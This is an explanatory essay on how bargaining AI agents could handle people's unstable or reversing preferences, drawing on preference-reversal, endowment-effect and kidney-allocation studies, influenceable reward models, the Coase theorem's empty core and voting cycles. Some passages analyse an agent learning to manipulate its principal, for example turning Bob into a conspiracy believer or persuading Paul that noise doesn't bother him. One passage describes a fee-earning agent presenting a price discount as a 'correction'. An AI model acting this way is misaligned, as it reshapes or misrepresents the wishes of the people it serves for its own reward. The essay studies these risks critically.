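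Random errors can't explain the pattern, because they would produce roughly as many reversals in the opposite direction. In a small experiment with careful instructions and gambling for real money, 11 of 14 students still reversed at least once. Grether and Plott tested the effect again in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). According to Collins and James (2015), the reversals survived their changes in method, although Cox and Grether made them less common in 1996.

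An agent that acts on every answer could lose money. Suppose Ann prices the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. Another agent sells her the long shot for $7, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys that back for $4. Ann now has no bet and $3 less, and the other agent can repeat the trades. A person would probably notice by the second round, but software that strictly follows three stored answers might not. Lichtenstein and Slovic reasonably point out that people's shortcuts may work well enough in a world that nobody has designed to exploit them, but a market in which other agents search for profitable trades might not be such a world.

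The same thing could happen with settlements. Ann might choose four guaranteed quiet evenings a week over a one-in-three chance that Ben gives up the trumpet, yet name a higher price for the chance.

### How much of the gap is real

Plott and Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap between buying and selling prices comes from experimental procedure, because people misunderstand an unfamiliar way of naming a price. Results from the token markets count against part of this objection, since a student who misread the forms would have misread them for tokens too. But each token had its value written on it, which students could copy even if they were unsure how to price a mug. Chapman and colleagues trained their participants and tested their understanding, and their findings held when they excluded people who failed attention checks. Procedure probably explains only part of the gap. An agent should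 therefore let its principal practise naming prices before it relies on any figure, since practice takes little effort.

John List objects that experienced traders may not behave like students who have just received a mug. List (2020) reviews later research in *Experimental tests of the endowment effect and the Coase theorem* and finds evidence both for and against the mug paper's conclusions. Even the original data contain a hint of learning. Kahneman and colleagues saw no systematic change over repeated markets, but in one class the median selling price fell from 3.8 times the median buying price to 1.8 times over five rounds. The students still made only 8 trades in the last round, although theory predicted 18 or 19.

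When an agent does the trading, it is unclear whose experience matters. Ann may sell her quiet once in her life, and she has to listen to the trumpet afterwards. Her agent may handle thousands of similar deals and can learn to haggle without any attachment to what it sells.

A more ordinary explanation is income. Ann can refuse any sum, but she can't pay money she doesn't have, and owning a valuable right makes her richer. Economists have generally thought this effect small. Hoffman and Spitzer cite an influential estimate by Robert Willig that it would usually separate the two prices by less than 5 per cent. Income can't explain the mug results, because the choosers were in the same financial position as the owners. But it may matter more for Ann, because years of quiet are a much bigger item than a mug and $40 may be all she has left at the end of the month.

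Her agent can check by treating her as a chooser and asking how much cash she would want in place of a quiet month if she were offered one or the other. An answer near $100 suggests that she bid only $40 because she was short of money, while an answer near $40 suggests that she asks for $100 because she doesn't want to give up what she has.

### Correcting the gap or representing it

Suppose Ann has practised naming prices, has plenty of money, and still asks $100 to sell an item she would pay only $40 to buy. Her agent could use the selling price when she owns the item and the buying price when she doesn't, or it could treat the gap as a bias and move her towards a single price.

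Kahneman and colleagues describe the gap as a fundamental characteristic of preferences, and don't expect experience or training to remove it. The agent also can't correct Ann's prices towards a true value, because no third measurement shows what quiet is "really" worth to her. It probably can't convert one price into the other by using a few small bets to measure her loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Chapman and colleagues found almost no link between people's loss aversion and the size of their gap, apart from some signs of one among students and the highest scorers on the intelligence test.

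They think one of the theories that fits better is that people are cautious when they are unsure what something is worth. If Ann feels that quiet is worth between $40 and $100, she won't give it up for less than $100 or pay more than $40 for it. On this view, she would rather miss a deal than make one she regrets, so her two prices aren't a mistake.

The first reason to correct Ann is those missed deals. Most of the chocolate bars stayed with whoever happened to win them, and a society of faithful agents would similarly leave many rights with whoever held them first. The second reason is that people change their minds when shown an inconsistency. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after learning how a trader could drain their winnings, while two insisted that their original answers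 reflected how they felt. This is decent evidence that many people see a reversal as an error, although the interviewer pressed harder on those who resisted. It is weaker evidence about Ann's two prices, which no trader can exploit in the same way because she buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one.

That difference seems to me the right place to draw the line.

An agent can refuse any series of trades that would leave Ann where she started but with less money, even if it doesn't know which of her answers was true. When her two prices differ, the agent should use the matching price unless Ann decides to change it.

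Suppose the agent instead lowers her asking price from $100 to $60 a month and sells her quiet to Ben for $65. If she still needs $100 to make up for the music, she loses $35 a month. If $50 turns out to be enough, she gains $15. A month's trial would help show which is true, provided she can end it and get her right to quiet back. Discounting everyone's asking price would be harder to defend, because 42 per cent of the people in the surveys asked no more for a ticket than they would have paid for it. It would also close more deals, so a company that earned a fee on each one would have a financial incentive to describe the discount as a correction.

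## Why people change their answers to the same question

Ann's two prices for quiet were answers to two different questions, one about buying and one about selling, so her agent could use the one that matched the law. But people also give different answers to the same question. An agent then has several answers from one person and no obvious reason to prefer one over the others.

To measure changes in people's answers, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions on different days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues did this in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), using choices about who should get a kidney.

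### Choosing between kidney patients

Participants read about two hypothetical patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, years of life gained from a transplant, number of child dependants and past violent crimes. A session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and people could do up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. In the two easiest of these, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four favoured each. The researchers analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

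They measured two kinds of consistency. Response stability is how often someone gives their own most common answer:

response stability = times the person chose their usual patient ÷ times they saw the comparison

If Rosa sees a comparison ten times and chooses Patient A eight times, her response stability is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. It can't fall below 0.5, because one of the two patients must get at least half of her choices.

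Rosa might change a few answers while still weighing the facts in the same way, or she might start weighing them differently. To look for the second kind of change, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each session's answers and compared what the models predicted for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Two models will agree on some pairs by luck, so the measure corrects for that:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

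Suppose Rosa's Monday and Thursday models agree on 80 per cent of the pairs, and would agree on 50 per cent by chance. Her model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

On average, people changed their answers to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often in the hard cases. Agreement between models was also lower when their sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

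An earlier, smaller pair of experiments found much the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in the other, over up to ten sessions. Answers changed about 1 per cent of the time in clear cases and 10 to 15 per cent of the time in controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 answered every repeated comparison the same way each time. Accidental choices explain little of this, because the second experiment asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. People also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, about 14 seconds rather than 9 in one comparison, which suggests they weren't being careless.

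Sixty answers are too few to show exactly how someone decides, so two models of the same person can disagree even if that person is consistent. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to the answers of an invented decision-maker who followed a fixed list of priorities. Those models agreed with one another about 88 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for models of a real person. More than half of the apparent disagreement between a person's sessions may therefore come from the fitting, and the rest from the person.

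Models of different people agreed about 74 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same person. This small difference probably exaggerates how much people change their answers. The models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person were each trained on a single session, which made them less accurate.

### Noise, tiredness or a change of mind

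Keswani and colleagues split people at the midpoint of each measure. Most people were either stable on both measures (147) or unstable on both (153).

People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went by. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have got tired and stopped weighing everything, and their choices look the same either way. An agent should trust their later answers in the first case and their earlier ones in the second.

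Another 55 people gave unsteady answers even though their models changed little. They weighed many facts in every session, but their answers to close cases varied, which looks like noise around a fixed rule. For the 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable, the weight they gave each fact changed a great deal from session to session. They also answered faster than the group of 55. They may have judged every case afresh, or answered partly at random.

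If Rosa's answers only vary around a fixed rule, a model trained on her first session should predict her answers in the fifth session as well as those in the second, but its predictions should get worse over time if the rule itself is changing. For the 153 people, prediction errors grew with the number of questions since training, clearly in three of four tests and marginally in the fourth. This suggests that at least some of them changed how they decided, though it doesn't show whether they had a good reason.

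Models were also wrong more often about these people than about the 147 stable ones, by 16 percentage points for one type of model trained on each person separately and by 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together. Better software can't close all of this gap. If Rosa chooses her usual patient 80 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts that choice will still be wrong 20 per cent of the time.

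Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices, but this may not be enough. Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them, and the ratings matched the choices worst among those with the steadiest answers. These participants apparently claimed to weigh more facts than they used, although two other ways of comparing reports with choices showed no clear difference.

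These experiments can't show how often Paul would change his price for a quiet evening. No real kidneys were at stake, and the participants were members of the public choosing for strangers, paid $12 an hour in the larger study. People with something at stake might decide more carefully, or they might agonise and waver more. Two weeks is also too short to reveal how preferences might change over a year-long contract. Only a third of the 1,227 people who passed the larger study's attention checks completed three sessions, so those who stayed may be unusually patient.

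The contrast between clear cases and close calls is more likely to hold elsewhere. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of AI responses and repeat the task three days later. Their choices were much less consistent when they had initially judged one response only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where people had judged one "much better".

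### Why prices are hard to pin down

An agent that bargains can't restrict itself to clear cases. A person's price is the amount at which they would be equally happy with the money or the thing, so choices near that price are always close. If Paul's price for giving up his quiet evening is about $12, he will reliably refuse $2 and accept $40, but his agent learns very little from those answers. It learns most by asking about $11 and $13, where he is most likely to change his mind. Boerstler and colleagues point out the same difficulty in kidney allocation, where the hardest cases are the most useful for learning how someone decides.

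If Paul is nearly indifferent to Nora's $12 offer, either answer leaves him about as well off, so a change in his answer needn't matter much to him. It matters more to other people, including Nora, who cares a good deal whether Paul's agent accepts. Similarly, a doctor may be indifferent between two kidney patients, but the patients care which of them the doctor chooses.

People sometimes change their answers because they have no opinion on the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines the ratings that companies use to train chatbots. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers collected 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and had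 formed one on the spot in 14. They would discard or downweight ratings of the first kind and use those of the second with caution.

But leaving out people who waver can change a group's decision. In another set of ratings, the more consistent people rated requests to a chatbot as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Dropping the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim that the new verdicts are better, and say that nobody yet knows whether filtering people this way improves the resulting AI. If Nora and Paul's building ignored every resident who had ever changed their mind about noise, it might well have different rules, and those residents could reasonably complain.

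### Which answer should count

When someone has given several answers, an agent could go by the first, the latest, an average, or the answer they would give after careful thought. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model for comparing such rules.

At each step, the world is in some state s and the person is in some state of mind θ. The agent takes an action a, which may change both. The function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each new state of the world s′ and each new state of mind θ′. The person's state of mind determines their reward function, which scores what happens at each step. Standard methods for training AI assume one fixed reward function and train the agent to maximize the total score. In this model, different states of mind can give the same step different scores, so somebody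 has to choose which state of mind's scores to add up.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently scores being left alone at 10 and seeing a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one would make him a believer, and he would then score conspiracy theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. Rₜ(θ) is the score that Bob in state of mind θ gives to step t. His state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. The table applies three of them to Bob over three steps, and adds a simple average.

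| Whose scores count | What the agent adds up | Leave Bob alone | Always show him theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | Rₜ(θ₀) | 30 | −300 |
| Bob at each moment | Rₜ(θₜ) | 30 | 100 |
| Bob at the end | Rₜ(θ_H) | 30 | 300 |
| Average of both Bobs | ½[Rₜ(now) + Rₜ(believer)] | −135 | 0 |

Only the first rule protects Bob. The second allows one bad step (−100) in exchange for two good ones (100 each), and the third ignores his original objection. The average favours the believer because he feels more strongly, and it assumes that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale, which many philosophers and economists would dispute.

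An agent that always follows a person's first answer can also go wrong. If Bob is already a believer when the agent first asks, the agent keeps him one, and tries to win him back if he loses interest. Asking him again periodically may not help, since a believer will say he wants more of the same. Following the first answer can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his first preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

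An agent could also keep a running average that gives recent answers more weight. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) analyses an assistant that works this way. Suppose Paul's price falls by 10 cents a week, and each week his agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards his current price. Once the gap settles, the estimate is $1 too high. A faster-moving average would shrink the gap but also follow more of Paul's passing moods. So the right speed depends on whether his answers are noisy or drifting, which was hard to tell in the kidney experiments.

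Tomašev and colleagues worry more that an assistant with an outdated picture of someone's values will hold that person back. In their model, people adapt to changing circumstances while the assistant pulls them towards its average of their past values. With the paper's default settings, people end up 20 steps' worth of change behind their circumstances without an assistant and 40 with one. These figures come from equations, not data from real users, and the equations assume that the assistant pulls people back. They also leave out random variation in what people want, so they include the drawback of averaging but not its main benefit.

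Using the answer that someone would give after careful thought seems more promising. Carroll and colleagues call this a privileged reward function. If Bob would reject conspiracy theories on reflection, the agent leaves him alone. But somebody has to decide which state of mind counts as the thoughtful one, and the scores alone don't provide a way to choose. Carroll and colleagues use the same scores to describe a case where an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She hates being nudged while she is tired, but is glad of it once she has more energy. Many people would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories and nudge Diana to exercise, but no rule based only on the scores can do both.

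The most cautious of the eight rules lets the agent act only if the person, in every possible state of mind, would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Under this rule, the agent leaves both Bob and Diana alone. The rule would also prevent any deal between Paul and Nora if Paul's price moves between $5 and $15. If Paul holds the right to quiet, his agent can't accept less than $15, and Nora will pay at most $10. If Nora holds the right to play, his agent can't offer more than $5, and she wants at least $10. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of their rules either pushes people in ways they may not want or is too cautious to be much use.

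### When the agent can change the answer

Bob's case gets worse when the agent can learn from experience, because it may learn to manipulate him without anyone programming it to. If its training rewards his satisfaction at each moment, it may learn that believers are easier to please. Paul's agent could likewise improve his satisfaction by getting him a better deal from Nora or by persuading him that he doesn't mind the piano, and the second might be easier. If it persuaded him, Paul would sincerely say in June that quiet was worth only $5. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a measure of how well an AI system satisfies people's stated preferences doesn't show whether the system respected those people or changed what they want.

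There is some experimental evidence of this danger. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Most people would welcome that change, which is one reason not to ban all influence. Another is that a tutor or therapy chatbot has to change people's minds sometimes to be useful.

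Making the agent short-sighted prevents some kinds of influence but encourages others. An agent that looks only one or two steps ahead has no reason to convert Bob, because the loss comes before the gain, but an agent that looks three steps ahead does. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this for a simple class of cases. If people would give higher average scores after being influenced, an agent that maximises their satisfaction at each moment will influence them, provided it looks far enough ahead. Clickbait, however, gets clicks now and loses readers' trust later, so a short-sighted system will use it even where a far-sighted one might not.

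Another approach is to judge the agent by what the person would have wanted if the agent had done nothing. This avoids rewarding the agent for its own persuasion, but nobody can observe what Paul would have wanted without an agent. It also gives the agent no credit for helping Paul think better than he would have on his own. And it doesn't resolve Derek's case, because he would still long to be a poet if the agent left him alone.

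### Three ways to freeze an answer

In practice, an agent needs a freezing rule, even if nobody can prove that it picks the right answer. The simplest rule fixes a date, such as the first of January, so that Paul has to answer only once. This prevents him and Nora from making deals that both would later welcome, and it may hold him to an unusual answer if he slept badly on New Year's Eve. Everyone, including an agent that earns a fee on each deal, would also know when to put pressure on him.

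Relying on a person's answer from a particular date is easier to defend if the person asked for it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later orders fast food when she is hungry. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now, but at least she foresaw this and chose it earlier. Paul has made no such choice if his agent happened to ask him on the first of January.

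Asking repeatedly works well against noise. Suppose Paul gives his usual answer 80 per cent of the time, and his answers on different days are independent. If the agent asks once, it has a 20 per cent chance of getting the unusual answer. If it asks on three days and takes the majority answer, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and with five days to about 6 per cent. If Paul's answers are split evenly, asking more often won't help, because he has no usual answer to find. If his preference is drifting, the majority answer may reflect what he wanted some time ago.

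The main drawback of repeating questions is that it takes Paul's time, which people may not be willing to give. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the larger kidney study, only 132 completed all five sessions, even though the researchers paid them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small sample of questions. Boerstler and colleagues would repeat questions only for decisions that are both difficult and important, since it doesn't matter much if someone wavers between a candy bar and a piece of fruit. Paul's agent might ask once about plans for tonight, but several times before signing a year-long commitment.

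A reflection period is a less demanding version of the same idea. Paul gives an answer on Monday, and his agent acts on it only if he confirms it on Thursday. If he again gives his usual answer 80 per cent of the time, he gives it on both days in 64 per cent of cases and gives his unusual answer on both days in only 4 per cent. In the other 32 per cent, his two answers conflict and the agent has nothing to act on. The agent could also influence him during the three days, so it may be better if somebody else asks the second question.

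This rule also burdens Nora, because she has to wait until Thursday and may then hear that there is no deal. If the agents treat conflicting answers as a refusal, the legal entitlement determines whether she plays, and this happens more often the less sure Paul is of what he wants.

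## A three-party dispute with no stable settlement

If Paul can't decide what quiet is worth to him, his deal with Nora may fall through. With three or more parties, bargaining can fail even when everyone's preferences are clear and stable. The economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published the standard example in 1981. Smoke from two factories, A and B, raises the costs of a laundry, C. All three firms care only about profit, and bargaining costs them nothing.

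### Two factories and a laundry

The firms can operate separately or make deals. C can pay a factory to close, and A and B can earn more by combining their businesses. The table shows profits per period, in thousands of dollars.

| Who makes a deal | Joint profit of those firms | Profit of the other firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | A 3, B 8, C 24 | 35 |
| A and B | 15 | C 24 | 39 |
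| A and C | 31 | B 8 | 39 |
| B and C | 36 | A 3 | 39 |
| All three | 40 | – | 40 |

The firms' combined earnings are highest when the laundry, C, pays both factories to close. The laundry then has clean air and earns $40,000, which is $5,000 more than the three firms earn in total when they act separately. Coase's original argument suggests that the firms will find this outcome and share the gain.

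Suppose the law lets the factories pollute. The three-way deal will last only if no pair of firms can do better by leaving it. If a, b and c are the amounts that A, B and C receive, in thousands, this means:

a + b ≥ 15

a + c ≥ 31

b + c ≥ 36

Adding the three lines gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 82, so a stable settlement needs at least $41,000, but the firms have only $40,000 to divide. However they divide it, some pair can earn more by leaving. The two-way deals produce only $39,000 in total, so they also fall short. The dispute therefore has an empty "core", the economists' term for the set of settlements that no subgroup can improve on for all its members by making its own deal.

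The three-way deal is only $1,000 a period short of being stable. With $41,000, A could receive $5,000, B $10,000 and C $26,000, and no pair could do better on its own. An outsider could add the missing $1,000, but the subsidy would use up everything the firms gain by moving from a two-way deal to a three-way one.

### How the deals go round

In his 1981 reply, *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase accepted the arithmetic and followed the bargaining deal by deal. He started from a three-way deal that gives A $4,750, B $9,750 and C $25,500. B and C receive $35,250 between them but could earn $36,000 as a pair, so they drop A and split the extra $750. A is now back to $3,000 and can tempt C away from B. The next table assumes that each new pair shares its gain equally.

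| Deal in force | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $4,750 | $9,750 | $25,500 |
| B and C | $3,000 | $10,125 | $25,875 |
| A and C | $4,062.50 | $8,000 | $26,937.50 |
| A and B | $5,531.25 | $9,468.75 | $24,000 |
| B and C again | $3,000 | $10,734.38 | $25,265.63 |

Both members of each new pair do better than they did under the previous deal. But after three changes of partner, B and C are together again, C earns less than in their first deal, and the three firms together earn $1,000 a period less than when they started.

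Each firm's preferences stayed the same throughout. It always wanted more money, and it would answer any question about its wishes the same way every time. An AI agent that understood its principal perfectly would still go through the same cycle, so better methods of learning what people want can't solve this problem.

Easier bargaining can make the instability worse. Medema notes that the firms can go on making new contracts forever only because bargaining is assumed to cost nothing. If each contract took six months of lawyers' time, the firms might keep a mediocre one for years. Krier's agents, which could form coalitions in an instant, might change partners many times a second.

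But bargaining costs don't always help. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) shows that their effect depends on how they grow with the number of parties. Suppose any agreement costs its members a flat $2,000 a period. The three-way deal is then worth $38,000. Each pair's profit also falls by $2,000, so the amount needed to satisfy all the pairs falls from $41,000 to $38,000, and the three-way deal becomes stable. If the cost is instead a fixed amount per member, the shortfall stays at $1,000. If costs rise faster than membership, for example because each firm has to talk to every other firm, the shortfall grows. Aivazian and Callen (2003) assumed costs of this last kind and concluded that bargaining costs aggravate the problem. So agents that lower bargaining costs could either remove a cost that was holding a settlement together or make a three-way deal easier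 to manage.

The cycling also occurs with real people. Aivazian, Callen and McCracken (2009), in *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem*, had people bargain in games with and without a core. When the core was empty, they went through more rounds of cycling and made more deals that paid less in total than they could have, especially when the rules didn't clearly say who held which rights.

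### Giving the right to the laundry

The cycle disappears if the factories are liable for their smoke. C can then stop both of them and earn $40,000 without paying anybody. To stay open, A and B would have to compensate C for the $16,000 it loses when they both pollute, but together they earn only $15,000. The result is stable because no group can make all its members better off.

In Coase's original argument, the entitlement determined only who ended up richer, but here it also determines whether the bargaining ever ends. A court that wanted a quick and lasting settlement could give the right to the laundry, but the factories would then lose the $11,000 a period they earn separately.

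Gonzalez and Marciano (2017), in *De nouveaux éclairages sur le théorème de Coase*, study the more common situation of one polluter and two victims. If the polluter needs the consent of both victims, a stable settlement always exists. If it needs the consent of only one particular victim, or of whichever victim will agree, they find cases where none exists. Marciano (2019), in *The social cost problem, rights, and the (non)empty core*, reports that the core is guaranteed to be non-empty, meaning that a stable settlement exists, only if the rights go to the polluter or to all the victims together. No assignment of rights can guarantee a stable settlement with full compensation unless some victim has a veto.

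Requiring everyone's consent guarantees that a stable deal exists when the parties know one another's costs. But in the case of the truck and its three households, the same requirement let household A ask $2.50 for fumes that cost it $1, which could stop the parties from reaching that deal.

### Contracts that hold the firms together

In one of his two answers to the factory example, Coase continued his table for six rounds and calculated what each firm would earn on average. The averages settled at about $4,333 for A, $9,333 for B and $25,333 for C. Each firm received more under the original three-way deal, so firms that foresaw the whole cycle would prefer to keep that deal. The exact averages depend on the starting point, how each pair splits its gain and the order of the deals. But the total is only $39,000 in every round, so C can always propose a deal that leaves all three better off.

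This shows that the firms have a good reason to want stability, but not that they can achieve it. B and C still gain $375 each by leaving today, and each may suspect that another firm will leave first. Coase did not insist on this argument. He relied more on his other answer, that Aivazian and Callen had assumed a very odd contract that anyone could break at will. Real contracts usually last for a fixed time and penalise a party that breaks them. Suppose A and B must each pay C $10,000 a period if they reopen, and C must pay $20,000 to any factory it leaves out of a new deal. B and C would together gain $750 by dropping A, but C would owe A $20,000, so they stay.

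Aivazian and Callen replied that penalty clauses are "simply irrelevant" in a world without bargaining costs. Medema answered that endless renegotiation is irrelevant there too, because it would take no time. For real agents, Coase's answer seems better. The economist Peter Bernholz later proved that binding contracts lead to an efficient outcome under fairly general conditions.

With binding contracts, the outcome depends on who signs first. Suppose the firms start out separately, pairs split their gains equally, and a contract binds its members unless they all agree to change it. If B and C sign first, they earn $10,000 and $26,000, and A stays at $3,000. All three can then gain by moving to the three-way deal, and an equal split of the extra $1,000 gives A $3,333. If A had signed first with either of the others, it would have ended up with $5,333. Being left out of the first contract therefore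 costs a firm $2,000 a period. A rule that holds everyone to their first contract would end the otherwise endless negotiation, but the firms would race to sign, and the one with the fastest agent would probably win.

Reputation could work in a similar way without a court. Guzzini and Palestrini assume that each broken agreement makes a firm's later deals more expensive, because nobody trusts it. If this cost is high enough, two firms that make a deal will not desert each other, and all three then agree to move to the better arrangement. The model doesn't guarantee that the firms will make a deal. It also requires other parties to know who broke which promise, which may be difficult if an agent can start again under a new name.

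Economists disagree about how much the example proves. Vind (1992), in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, calls it a mistake in logic to conclude from the example that the Coase theorem is false. Under the theorem, any stable outcome will be efficient, so a case with no stable outcome can't contradict it. This is correct, but it doesn't help an agent that has to reach a settlement.

The economist Jean Magnan de Bornier raised a more practical objection. He traced the instability to the extra $4,000 that A and B earn by combining. Without it, they would earn $11,000 as a pair, and the firms would need only $39,000 to satisfy every pair. A split of $3,500, $8,500 and $28,000 would then be stable. If combining is so profitable, A and B would presumably have merged already, leaving C with only one firm to bargain with. Medema also cites a calculation by Alex Robson that, if all possible profit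 figures are equally likely, the theorem holds in five cases out of six. But profits in real disputes aren't random draws, so this calculation is a poor guide to how often agents would meet an empty core.

### A vote that goes in circles

A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose Paul, Nora and Leo, who owns the top flat, must choose a policy on evening music in their building. Option X bans music after eight, Y soundproofs Nora's flat at everyone's expense, and Z makes no rule. Paul wants quiet, so he ranks them X, Y, Z. Nora wants to play, so she ranks them Y, Z, X. Leo likes the occasional party and hates spending money, so he ranks them Z, X, Y.

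Paul and Leo prefer X to Y, Paul and Nora prefer Y to Z, and Nora and Leo prefer Z to X. So X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each time by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Each resident has a consistent ranking, but if an agent is told to do what most residents want, most of them will prefer another option to whichever one it picks.

The residents can still get a decision by voting on two options and then putting the winner against the third, but the option that enters last always wins. If they begin with X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If they begin with Y and Z, they end up with X, and if they begin with Z and X, they end up with Y.

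When people think ahead, a different option wins, but the order of the contests still determines which one, as the table shows. In the contest that starts with X and Y, for example, Paul can see that X would lose to Z, his least favourite, whereas Y would beat Z. He therefore votes for Y, and Y wins.

| Option that enters last | Winner if people vote for what they like better at each stage | Winner if everyone thinks ahead |
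|---|---|---|
| X | X | Z |
| Y | Y | X |
| Z | Z | Y |

One person can create or remove the cycle. Suppose Leo learns that a grant will pay part of the soundproofing bill, and now ranks the options Z, Y, X. He has only swapped his two least favourites, but Y now beats both X and Z, so it wins whatever order the votes are taken in. If Leo wavers between X and Y, as people did over close choices in the kidney experiments, the building may have a majority winner one week and none the next.

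Leo also has a reason to fake the change. Suppose he really ranks the options Z, Y, X, and the first vote is between X and Y. If he votes honestly, Y wins. If he pretends to prefer X, X reaches the final vote and loses to Z, his favourite. An agent that sees Leo move from Y to X can't tell whether he changed his mind, wavered at random or voted strategically because he knew the order of the votes.

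### What no voting rule can do

A different way of counting votes might seem to solve the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking is free of such difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the five conditions in their modern form. In plain words, the method should:

- work for any rankings that people might have;
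- produce a group ranking, with ties if necessary but never a cycle;
- place one option above another whenever everybody does;
- have no "dictator", meaning a person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's;
- compare any two options using only how people rank those two.

Arrow's theorem shows that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting between pairs fails because it can produce a cycle. Points systems avoid cycles but break the last condition. Suppose five residents give two points to their favourite option, one to the next and none to the last. Three rank the options X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. Y wins with 7 points to X's 6, although three of the five prefer X to Y. If somebody withdraws Z, which came last with 2 points, and each resident gives one point to their favourite of the remaining two, X beats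 Y by 3 points to 2. Someone who can add or remove an option with no chance of winning can therefore change the winner.

Some people, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others reply that a sensible method needn't meet every condition. For example, requiring a method to handle any possible ranking seems excessive when three people are dividing a pie and everyone knows that each wants the biggest slice.

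Arrow's methods also use only rankings, so they ignore how strongly people feel. He thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Payments are a rough way around this, because Nora can show that she cares more than Leo by offering more. But the factories and the laundry measured everything in dollars and still couldn't settle, because they had to agree on both which arrangement earned the most and who would get the money.

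In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that the order of votes can matter even more when policies vary in several ways at once. Suppose residents have to decide when quiet hours begin and how large the monthly service charge should be. Each resident has an ideal combination and prefers options closer to it. Unless their ideals happen to balance so that one combination never loses a majority vote, a series of such votes can lead from any combination to any other, including one that everybody dislikes.

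Suppose a landlord refunds $90 to three residents, Nora, Paul and Leo, who plan to share it equally. Nora chairs the meeting and proposes $45 each for herself and Paul, with nothing for Leo. Paul supports her and the motion passes. She then proposes $85 for herself, $5 for Leo and nothing for Paul. Leo supports her because $5 is better than nothing. Nora then closes the meeting, having raised her share from $30 to $85 in two votes. Paul could have stopped her by voting against the first motion, but he would have had a reason to do so only if he had expected the second.

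### Rules that make a decision stick

Legislatures face the same problem but don't overturn their decisions every day. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast explained this in 1981 with the idea of a structure-induced equilibrium, an outcome that lasts because the rules keep rival proposals from coming to a vote. For example, a committee may control which bills on its subject reach the floor, or members may have to vote on one issue at a time.

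Suppose soundproofing costs each of the three residents $20 and is worth $90 to Nora and nothing to the others. A bike shed also costs each resident $20 and is worth $90 to Leo and nothing to the others. If the residents vote on each project separately, both lose two to one. As a package, the projects leave Nora and Leo each $50 better off and Paul $40 worse off, so the package beats doing nothing. But Nora and Paul prefer the soundproofing alone to the package, and Paul and Leo prefer doing nothing to the soundproofing alone, which completes a cycle.

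An ordering rule that requires a separate vote on each project and forbids packages ends the dispute. The residents reject both projects, and nobody can propose the combination to reopen the question. Compared with passing the package, Paul saves $40 and Nora and Leo lose $50 each, so the group misses out on a net gain of $60. If the projects had been less valuable, the same rule could have prevented a wasteful package. The decision would be stable in both cases, so its stability doesn't show that it was a good one.

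Riker objected in 1980 that people choose the rules too. People who dislike the outcomes a rule reliably produces will try to change the rule, so a dispute over outcomes becomes a dispute over rules. He called institutions "congealed tastes". Nora and Leo, who form a majority for their package, can also repeal the ban on packages. The ban will last only if repealing it is harder than approving a project, perhaps because a repeal needs all three votes. But then Paul alone can block a repeal, and the others may reasonably ask who gave him that power.

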